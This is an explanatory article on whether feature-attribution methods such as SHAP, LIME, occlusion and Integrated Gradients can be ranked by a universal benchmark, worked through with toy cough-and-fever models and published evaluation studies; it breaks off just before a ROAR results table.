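# Universal benchmarks for explanation methods: can all attribution techniques be scored on one scale?

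## Attribution methods and the case for a common benchmark

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to that output. The features may be the fields of a loan application, the words of a news story or the pixels of a photograph. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, and data scientists in medicine, finance and law use them to check what their models rely on. Two methods often give different answers for the same prediction, so several research groups have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data, models, scoring formulas and rules for comparing methods. The most ambitious aim is a universal benchmark, which would score every attribution method on one scale.

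### What goes in and what comes out

An attribution method takes a trained model *f* and one input *x* and returns an attribution vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of *x*. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation because the method doesn't change the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these methods also need something to compare the input with, even if the user never sees it. This reference value stands in for a feature when the method treats the feature as absent. Common choices are zero, the average over the data and a blurred copy of the image.

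Five methods appear often in the literature. The simplest is occlusion, which replaces one feature with its reference value, records how far the model's output falls, and restores the feature before moving on to the next. On images, a feature is usually a square patch.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method starts from the reference and adds the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in output when it is added. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of algorithms that compute these averages or estimate them, since the computation needed for an exact answer doubles with every extra feature for an arbitrary model.

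LIME makes many copies of the input, each with some features switched off, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

Integrated Gradients needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The method averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's input value minus its reference value.

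Grad-CAM is for image networks built from convolutional layers. It takes the feature maps from a late layer, weights each map by how strongly the score for the chosen class responds to it, and adds them up. The result is a coarse heatmap of the regions that supported the class.

### One prediction, two attribution vectors

A model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show how methods come apart:

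f = 80·(Cough AND Fever) + 10·Cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) draws this function as a small decision tree, and *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) includes it as a test in its benchmark. The function can be read as a toy risk score. A patient with both cough and fever is the input (1,1) and scores 90. The reference is a patient with neither symptom, (0,0), who scores 0. Cough alone gives 10 and fever alone gives 0.

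Occlusion removes one symptom at a time from the patient who has both:

- Cough: f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 90 − 0 = 90
- Fever: f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 90 − 10 = 80

Its attribution vector is (90, 80). For Shapley values there are two orders in which the symptoms can arrive:

| Order of arrival | Credit to Cough | Credit to Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, then Fever | 10 − 0 = 10 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Fever, then Cough | 90 − 0 = 90 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
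| Average | 50 | 40 |

The attribution vector is now (50, 40). Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The occlusion vector, (90, 80), shows how much lower the score would be if this patient lacked one symptom and kept the other. The Shapley vector, (50, 40), divides the whole 90 points between the two symptoms. Occlusion's numbers add up to 170, nearly twice the score, because each symptom gets full credit for the 80 points that only the pair can produce. Shapley values split those 80 points equally.

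Gevaert and Saeys (2024) show in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that occlusion, LIME and the Shapley methods are all built from three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise what happens after the removals. In the cough-and-fever example, the first two choices are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the summary.

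If symptoms can take fractional values and multiplication replaces AND, Integrated Gradients also gives (50, 40), while the plain gradient at (1,1) gives (90, 80). LIME gives (50, 40) if it weights all four combinations of symptoms equally. If the weight instead shrinks by the same factor for each symptom switched off, LIME's result moves towards (90, 80) as that factor gets smaller. So a setting that many users never change can shift LIME's result from the answer to one question towards the answer to the other. Grad-CAM can't be applied because the model has no convolutional layers.

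### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Both vectors put Cough ahead of Fever, but on real data even the order often differs between methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, not about the numbers themselves. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

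The team turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the *k* most important features from each of two explanations and computes the fraction they share. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two compare how the explanations order a set of features the user picks. The team then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

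One dataset, COMPAS, lists seven features for each of 4,937 American criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on news text, where most pairs agreed on the exact rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the unit of analysis. LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked on whole segments of an image, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

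The pattern on COMPAS is more informative than the averages. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. This split looks systematic. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature. Gradient×Input multiplies a sensitivity by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies one by the feature's distance from the reference, so a feature with a value of zero may get no credit even if the model is very sensitive to it.

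Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half from academia and half from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, and Gradient×Input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper came out. In another third, participants said that one explanation better matched their intuition. That second reason is alarming because people use these methods to find out when a model is not doing what they expect, and choosing the explanation that looks right discards that information.

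Fourteen of the participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary heuristic or no idea what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people, which is too small a sample to rely on the exact percentage. But the interviews support the same conclusion, and it is hard to see what else practitioners could have done in 2022, when they had no accepted standard to consult.

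This is the practical case for a benchmark, and the paper ends with a call for principled evaluation metrics. But the study cannot establish that any of the explanations was wrong. In a variant of the toy model, 80·(Cough OR Fever) + 10·Fatigue, occlusion gives (0, 0, 10) for a patient with all three symptoms, because removing cough or fever alone changes nothing while the other remains. Shapley values give (40, 40, 10). Fatigue is the most important feature in the first vector and the least important in the second. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, so scoring one method above the other also means choosing which question an explanation should answer.

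### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies ways of evaluating explanations by how close they come to real use. Most of the field still uses this classification.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors diagnose patients with it and the experimenters count the errors they catch. The experiment should also compare the explanation with ones written by humans. This method gives the most direct evidence, but it is the most expensive because it takes experts' time.

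Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to alter the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without human participants. A computer can apply the formula to thousands of explanations overnight. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They leave open which proxies suit which real-world applications.

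Nearly every benchmark that aims at a universal ranking works at this last level, because nobody can run a hospital trial for every new method. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic datasets and handcrafted models, states that it is limited to technical evaluation.

### What supporters expect from a benchmark

Supporters of a common benchmark object first to hand-picked comparisons. According to Belaid and colleagues, researchers who propose a new method usually publish it with their own set of tests, and their papers are too short to cover all the tests already in the literature. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* adds that evaluations often rely on one or a few metrics, which raises the risk of selection bias and hides conflicts between metrics. It responds by covering 17 methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations. A shared set of tests that a method's inventors did not write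 is an improvement, even if the final ranking turns out to be unreliable.

A common benchmark could also save time for practitioners who want to choose a method carefully. Few people could read all the literature on evaluating explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky et al. found 362 relevant publications and sorted their contributions into 41 groups of similar metrics. Belaid and colleagues want a layperson to be able to compare methods by a single score and an average running time, with detailed results available to anyone who needs them.

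The best-supported benefit of a common benchmark is that it exposes failures. Lundberg and colleagues tested several importance measures then in use on the cough-and-fever tree, and this two-input model was enough to reveal errors in three of them. They used the model's average output of 25 as the starting point instead of (0,0). The Saabas method, one of the three, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in average output at its own branch. That average rises from 25 to 50 at the Cough branch and from 50 to 90 at the Fever branch, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40. Yet Cough is more important, because it has the same effect as Fever plus 10 points of its own. Two global measures, gain and split count, also ranked Fever above Cough, and gain was widely used to select features.

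This kind of result needs a good test and someone willing to publish the failures, but not a universal scale. *XAI-Units* takes roughly that position. It presents itself as a response to the disagreement problem but disclaims any definitive ranking of methods.

### What one scale for all methods requires

A universal ranking has to meet five requirements, and the toy model already puts pressure on most of them.

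A common benchmark needs comparable outputs. Occlusion returns drops in the model's output, LIME returns regression coefficients, and Shapley values are shares of a total. Grad-CAM heatmaps cover regions, while other methods score single pixels. A benchmark can convert these outputs to a common form, but the choice of conversion affects how much the methods appear to differ. Dividing each toy vector by its sum gives (0.53, 0.47) for occlusion and (0.56, 0.44) for Shapley values, which is a slight difference, while keeping only the order of the features makes the two results identical.

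A common benchmark needs a property that is worth measuring for every method on the list. The usual candidate is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on a given input. But faithfulness can be defined in more than one way, and each of the two methods here scores best under the definition that matches the question it answers. If the entries of a faithful vector must add up to the change in output from the reference, then (50, 40) is perfect and (90, 80) overshoots by 80. If each entry must instead equal the drop in output when that feature alone is removed, then (90, 80) is perfect and (50, 40) is off by 40 on both symptoms.

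The metric must be valid, meaning that a high score reliably indicates the property being measured. The benchmark version of the cough-and-fever test passes any method that ranks Cough above Fever. Both vectors pass, as they should, but so would a broken program that returned (1, 0) for every patient. Passing a single test like this is therefore weak evidence that a method is good, although failing it can reveal a bad one.

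The aggregation rule, which combines many scores into one, also needs to be justified. If one method scores highest on faithfulness and another gives steadier explanations when the input barely changes, the overall winner depends on how much each property counts. Equal weighting is also a choice, and users need a reason to accept it.

Finally, the results have to carry over to models and uses that the benchmark did not include. The disagreement study gives some reason to doubt that they would. LIME and KernelSHAP were nearly interchangeable on segmented photographs but far apart on news text, so comparing them on one kind of data is a poor guide to the other. Uses also vary. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real-world task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance on that task in each cell. A universal ranking implies that the methods would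 finish in the same order in every row. Checking this directly would take a lot of work, since each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

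## The properties that benchmarks measure

Benchmarks score attribution methods on several properties, because an explanation can be good in one respect and poor in another. Most metrics measure one of six properties: faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, sensitivity to randomised model weights, compactness, localisation, and agreement with human annotation. Faithfulness has the most metrics, and these can give contradictory results even on a model with two inputs.

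### Faithfulness as prediction

To compute most faithfulness metrics, an evaluator changes some features, records how far the model's output moves, and checks whether the attributions match that movement. In the formulas below, *f* is the model, *x* is the input and φ is the attribution vector. *S* is any set of features, φ(S) is the sum of their attributions, and drop(S) is the fall in the model's output when every feature in *S* takes its reference value.

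Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the attributions as predictions and measure their mean squared error:

infidelity = mean over I of [I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here *I* is a perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature. I·φ multiplies each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds up the results. The evaluator chooses which perturbations to average over, and a lower score is better. In the cough-and-fever model, removing a symptom always subtracts 1, so the formula reduces to the mean of [φ(S) − drop(S)]². (For features with other values, attributions that are already shares of the output need rescaling first.)

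Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, is less strict:

faithfulness correlation = Pearson correlation between φ(S) and drop(S), over sets S of n features

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The evaluator fixes the set size *n* and draws sets at random. A high score means that larger attributions go with larger drops, but it doesn't measure the size of the attributions, since doubling all of them leaves the score unchanged. In the two-symptom model with *n* = 1, there are only two sets, so any vector that puts Cough ahead of Fever scores 1.

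### How the choice of removals decides the winner

Infidelity depends on the size of the attributions, so it can distinguish the cough-and-fever model's two attribution vectors, (90, 80) from occlusion and (50, 40) from Shapley values.

| Removal | Actual drop | Occlusion's prediction | Squared error | Shapley prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 1,600 |
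| Fever only | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Both together | 90 | 170 | 6,400 | 90 | 0 |
| Mean of all three | | | 2,133 | | 1,067 |

Occlusion scores better when the evaluator removes one symptom at a time. Shapley values score better when the evaluator removes both symptoms together, and also when it averages over all three removals. The model, the patient, the reference value and the two explanations are the same in every row, so the ranking depends only on the choice of perturbations. It reverses when joint removals make up 20% of the total.

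The vector (63.3, 53.3) has the lowest possible error under the three-way average, about 711, so neither of the earlier vectors is optimal. The error can't reach zero because the two single drops add up to 170 while the joint drop is only 90. So a poor infidelity score may reflect an interaction in the model that no list of separate contributions could reproduce.

Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator removes single features, and that the plain gradient is the limit as those single-feature changes shrink to zero. They also prove that Shapley values have the lowest infidelity under a particular weighting of feature sets that gives infinite weight to removing all features at once. The infinite weight forces the attributions to add up to the full 90 points, and of those that do, (50, 40) has the smallest error when single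 features are removed.

The paper correctly presents this as a unification of existing methods, but it also makes an infidelity score hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the team removed square patches, and an explanation they had optimised for those removals scored 2.27. KernelSHAP scored 5.78, and the gradient-based methods scored between 13.9 and 16.0. When the team switched to the Shapley weighting, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

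Their test with people suggests that the metric is useful when the perturbations fit the question. They built images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. For this test they perturbed a whole half at a time. Sixteen participants said which half they thought each model used. Participants were right 88% of the time with the explanation optimised for these perturbations, and between 47% and 53% of the time, about chance, with three standard gradient-based explanations. The gap is large, though there were only 32 judgements per explanation.

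### Metrics that use only the top features

Some metrics ignore the size of the attributions and test a selected set of features, called a rationale. A rationale *R* may come directly from a method, or the evaluator may take the *k* features with the highest attributions. ERASER, a benchmark for text models by DeYoung and colleagues, has two such metrics:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

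sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

In both, *f* is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness shows that the prediction depends on the selected words. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score shows that the selected words alone are enough to support the prediction.

The second toy model, 80·(Cough OR Fever) + 10·Fatigue, shows that these claims are different. A patient with all three symptoms scores 90. If the rationale is Cough, keeping only Cough leaves 80 points, so sufficiency is 10, which is good. But deleting Cough changes nothing because Fever remains, so comprehensiveness is 0. If the rationale is Fatigue, sufficiency is a poor 80, but comprehensiveness is a better 10. The two metrics therefore rank Cough and Fatigue in opposite orders.

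Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four yes-or-no features in which three metrics pick three different winners. The model's score for the input is 20. They compare three attribution vectors and use the top two features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution vector | Infidelity, single removals (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
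|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric correctly computes a different quantity, so more careful measurement would not make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of features alone does not specify whether the claim is that the prediction depends on them, that they suffice for it, or that the numbers assigned to them predict changes in the output. The claim has to be specified before a score can be interpreted.

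Deletion and insertion curves avoid fixing a single *k*. Write T(k) for the top *k* of the *d* features:

deletion score = average of f(x without T(k)) for k = 0, 1, …, d

insertion score = average of f(T(k) alone) for k = 0, 1, …, d

These averages approximate the area under each curve. A low deletion score means the output falls soon after the top features are removed, and a high insertion score means it rises quickly as they are added to a blank or blurred input. In the cough-and-fever model, deleting Cough first gives outputs of 90, 0 and 0, an average of 30. Deleting Fever first gives 90, 10 and 0, an average of 33.3. Inserting Cough first also scores better, averaging 33.3 against 30 for Fever first. Occlusion and Shapley values both rank Cough first, so they tie on both metrics, whereas infidelity gave opposite results.

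Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, make small random changes instead of removals. Their metrics are the Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) and on Unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with small Gaussian noise added to the features in T(k)

PGU = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with small Gaussian noise added to all the other features

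The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts. A high PGI and a low PGU are good. OpenXAI combines the results for every *k* into an area under the curve. These scores show whether, near the input, the output is most sensitive to the top features, but not how the output would change if a feature were absent.

On HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants, the plain gradient and LIME both had a PGI of 0.076 for a logistic regression model. SHAP had 0.045, barely above the 0.039 of a baseline that assigns importance at random. SHAP's attributions are not random, but they measure contributions relative to a reference, while PGI rewards sensitivity to small changes. SHAP's low score probably reflects that mismatch more than any error in the calculation.

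### Stability, and what happens when the model is unstable

Stability metrics compare the explanations of nearly identical inputs. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change within a chosen radius *r*:

max-sensitivity = max of ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(x) is the attribution vector for input *x*, x′ is a nearby input, and the double bars measure the length of a vector. OpenXAI uses relative changes instead:

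relative input stability = max over x′ of (‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖) ÷ (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖)

Two variants replace the change in the input with the change in either the model's output probabilities or its internal representation. Despite the name, a lower score means a more stable explanation.

A good max-sensitivity score shows that small changes in the input don't change the explanation much, but it doesn't show that the explanation is right. Yeh and colleagues point out that any constant explanation has a max-sensitivity of zero, so a program that returned (1, 0) for every patient would score zero too.

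Stability and faithfulness conflict when the model is unstable. Suppose the cough-and-fever model counts a temperature of 38.0 °C or more as a fever. A coughing patient at 38.0 scores 90, with a Shapley vector of (50, 40). At 37.9 the same patient scores 10, and the vector becomes (10, 0). An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of these temperatures, but it would get the better stability score. A doctor might also want to know about the jump. OpenXAI reduces the problem by comparing only neighbours with the same prediction, although the features a model relies on can change sharply while its prediction stays the same.

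Yeh and colleagues show that the two properties need not conflict. Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both when the explanation varies much more than the model does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

OpenXAI reports the opposite result on smoothing, though the models and formulas differ. For a logistic regression model on German credit data, relative input stability on a logarithmic scale was −0.01 for the plain gradient, 8.87 for SmoothGrad and 12.84 for random attributions. SmoothGrad draws random noise, so its output varies slightly between runs, and dividing that variation by a tiny change in the input can produce a very large value. Across OpenXAI's datasets, LIME and SmoothGrad were among the best methods on PGI but scored in the same range as random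 attributions on stability. Anyone combining these scores into one ranking would have to decide how heavily to penalize that instability.

### Randomising the model's weights

An edge detector can outline a bird in a photograph without using a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some attribution heatmaps looked very similar to such outlines. They proposed replacing the model's learned weights with random ones, explaining the same image again, and comparing the two heatmaps. If the heatmap hardly changes, it contains little information about what the model learned.

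The cascading version of the test starts at the output layer and works down, randomising one more layer at each step until no trained weights remain. An independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The team compared heatmaps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and by two measures of image similarity. A companion test trains a new model on shuffled labels, so that it memorises meaningless answers.

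The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The heatmaps from both failing methods barely changed even when the whole network was random. This mattered because Guided Backpropagation produces some of the cleanest pictures, and people had been judging methods largely by appearance.

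For other methods, the result depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input still showed the bird after several rounds of randomisation. Their rank correlation with the originals stayed high when the team ignored signs, but fell to about zero almost immediately when signs were included. Yeh and colleagues found the same split when they randomised only the last layer of an image network. Correlations for four standard gradient-based methods were between 0.10 and 0.18 with signs and between 0.57 and 0.62 without. Even Grad-CAM, which passed, did poorly on one of Adebayo and colleagues' own measures, the structural similarity index, where its heatmaps were among those that changed least, along with those of the two failing methods.

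Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only object, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it. Their heatmaps could then match even if the method reports each network accurately. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the evaluator uses.

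Their revision repeats the test on tasks where a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed. The evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps for two methods, and the original failures on ordinary images still stand, but the result shows that those failures don't rule the method out for every task. The plain gradient also passes, so the revised test is less able to distinguish between methods.

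The order of randomisation also matters. When only the top layers have been randomised, the lower layers keep their trained weights and may pass strong signals upwards, so part of an accurate heatmap could reasonably survive. Binder and colleagues (2022) criticise this top-down procedure in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*.

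Passing the test is weak evidence. A program that returned new random noise for every request would pass perfectly, because its heatmaps would never resemble each other. Researchers still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to a new image model, finds low similarity, and suggests that the highlighted regions are therefore what the model sees. Low similarity shows at most that the heatmap depends on the model's weights.

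### Compactness, localisation and human annotation

Compactness metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, a benchmark for text classifiers, use two. One is the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, where a higher value means that fewer words hold most of the attribution. The other is entropy:

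complexity = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is feature *j*'s share of the total absolute attribution, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over all features. The result is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and highest when all features have equal shares. A low value means the explanation is short, which may make it easier to read.

A low complexity score doesn't show that the model's reasoning is simple. For the patient with cough, fever and fatigue, occlusion's vector (0, 0, 10) has a complexity of 0, the best possible score. The Shapley vector (40, 40, 10) has a complexity of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.10. Yet removing all three symptoms lowers the output by 90, which the Shapley vector predicts exactly, while occlusion's vector predicts a fall of 10. If the evaluator uses that removal to measure faithfulness, occlusion scores better on compactness and Shapley scores better on faithfulness.

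Localisation metrics are used mostly for images. The evaluator marks a region, typically a box around an object, and measures how much of the attribution falls inside it or checks whether the highest-scoring pixel does. A high score shows that the heatmap lands on the object, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses the object too. In Yeh and colleagues' bird-and-frog images, a heatmap that covered the bird would score perfectly on localisation but be wrong about the model that relied on the caption.

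Agreement with human annotation, often called plausibility, has the same weakness. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative, and the metric compares these with the words the explanation ranks highly. EvalxNLP includes an F1 score for individual words, which combines precision (the share of selected words that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the explanation selected). A looser version counts a passage as a match if the overlap exceeds 50%. A third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off.

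A high plausibility score shows that the explanation resembles human reasoning, which is reassuring if the model reasons as people do. But if the model has learned that a certain director's films get bad reviews, a faithful explanation should highlight the director's name, and its plausibility score will be lower as a result. Rewarding plausibility would then favour a method that hides this fault in the model.

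In Dhaini and colleagues' own comparison, on a sentiment model for film reviews, a different method led on each of three properties. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's internal activations back to the input, had the best overall faithfulness scores. Integrated Gradients led on complexity and SHAP on plausibility.

### Twelve properties and the toolkits that measure them

The list of desirable properties is longer than these six. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and grouped their evaluation methods under twelve properties, the Co-12. The table lists them beside the metric families in Quantus, a widely used open-source toolkit. Quantus uses its own categories, so the match is approximate.

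| Co-12 property | What it concerns | Closest family in Quantus |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How accurately the explanation represents the model | Faithfulness, randomisation |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Faithfulness, axiomatic |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | None |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Robustness |
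| Contrastivity | Whether the explanation differs for a different outcome | Randomisation, in part |
| Covariate complexity | How complex the features in the explanation are | None |
| Compactness | The size of the explanation | Complexity |
| Composition | Its format and organisation | None |
| Confidence | Whether it includes reliable information about uncertainty | None |
| Context | Its relevance to the user's needs | None |
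| Coherence | Its agreement with prior knowledge | Localisation, in part |
| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it | None |

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, count 27 metrics in Quantus: nine for faithfulness, six for localisation, four for robustness, three for complexity, three axiomatic and two for randomisation. Axiomatic metrics test whether attributions follow mathematical rules, such as adding up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference input. Of the other toolkits they compare, Captum and AIX360 have two metrics each, TorchRay has one, and LEAF has four but works only with LIME and SHAP.

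Most of the properties missing from Quantus are ones that no formula applied to an attribution vector can measure. Composition, context and controllability concern how someone presents an explanation and who uses it. The omission of consistency is harder to explain, because an evaluator could run LIME twice on the same input with different random samples and measure the difference. Someone who has to justify a decision would want to know the result.

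Nauta and colleagues recommend combining several evaluation methods to cover as many of the twelve properties as possible, but in practice researchers cover fewer. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, addresses five: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by how much different attribution methods agree with each other. This is a doubtful substitute for agreement with prior knowledge, since related methods such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad may agree only because they are constructed similarly.

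The type of data narrows the choice further. Pereira and colleagues excluded localisation because a table row has no spatial regions, axiomatic tests because they often suit only certain methods, and randomisation because it is more useful for deep networks. That left five metrics for three properties. One metric, which removes features in order of importance, existed in Quantus only for images, so the team had to reformat each table row as if its columns were pixels.

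## Removing features and choosing a reference value

Evaluators cannot simply delete a feature, because a trained model requires a value in every input position. Most faithfulness metrics therefore replace the feature with a reference value, and the choice of that value can determine which attribution method scores highest.

### Why the altered input may be strange

The value that replaces a removed feature is usually black, grey or the dataset's average colour in photographs, and often a mask token or a vector of zeros in text.

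The model still returns an output for the altered input, but it learned from unaltered ones. Suppose the cough-and-fever model took a temperature in degrees Celsius, and the evaluator deleted that feature by setting it to zero. No patient in the training data had a body temperature of 0 °C, so the model never learned how to respond to that value. If the output falls, the deletion score alone can't show whether the model lost evidence it relied on or reacted to an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything it was trained on.

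Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% after they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it was unfamiliar with such images.

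A less disruptive replacement doesn't always solve this. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled deleted pixels by inpainting, which extends the surrounding image into the gap. When pixels were selected using Integrated Gradients, the network's output fell fastest at first but then leveled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network.

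### One patient, two winners

The reference also matters when every altered input is realistic. In the yes-or-no version of the model, 80·(Cough AND Fever) + 10·Cough, all four combinations of symptoms describe real patients. So far the reference for the patient with both symptoms has been (0,0), a patient with neither. The reference could instead be (1,0), a patient who coughs but has no fever, which would be a sensible comparison in a chest clinic where nearly everyone coughs.

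| | Reference (0,0) | Reference (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when Cough takes its reference value | 90 − 0 = 90 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| Drop when Fever takes its reference value | 90 − 10 = 80 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Deletion score, Cough first (lower is better) | **30** | 63.3 |
| Deletion score, Fever first (lower is better) | 33.3 | **36.7** |

With reference (0,0), an explanation that ranks Cough first scores best. With reference (1,0), deleting Cough changes nothing because it replaces a 1 with a 1, so an explanation that ranks Fever first scores best. Neither result is a mistake, because the first reference compares this patient with a healthy person and the second compares the patient with other people who have a cough.

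Many attribution methods use their own reference value, which can differ from the evaluator's. The Shapley values are (50, 40) with reference (0,0) and (0, 80) with reference (1,0). An evaluator who deletes features using reference (1,0) will mark down (50, 40), even though it is correct for reference (0,0). If a benchmark doesn't report both references, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad method or from mismatched references.

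### Retraining the model: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues' own answer to the out-of-distribution problem is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions with the average value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
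3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the matching altered test set. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

The new network is trained on images that contain the substitute colour, so it can learn to ignore that colour. The team checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When the network was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

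The main experiment used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). It covered 18 variants of attribution methods and 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 networks in all. Half of the datasets kept the top pixels instead of removing them, which separated the methods poorly. The two controls, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel edge detector, did not use the model. The table gives the accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed.

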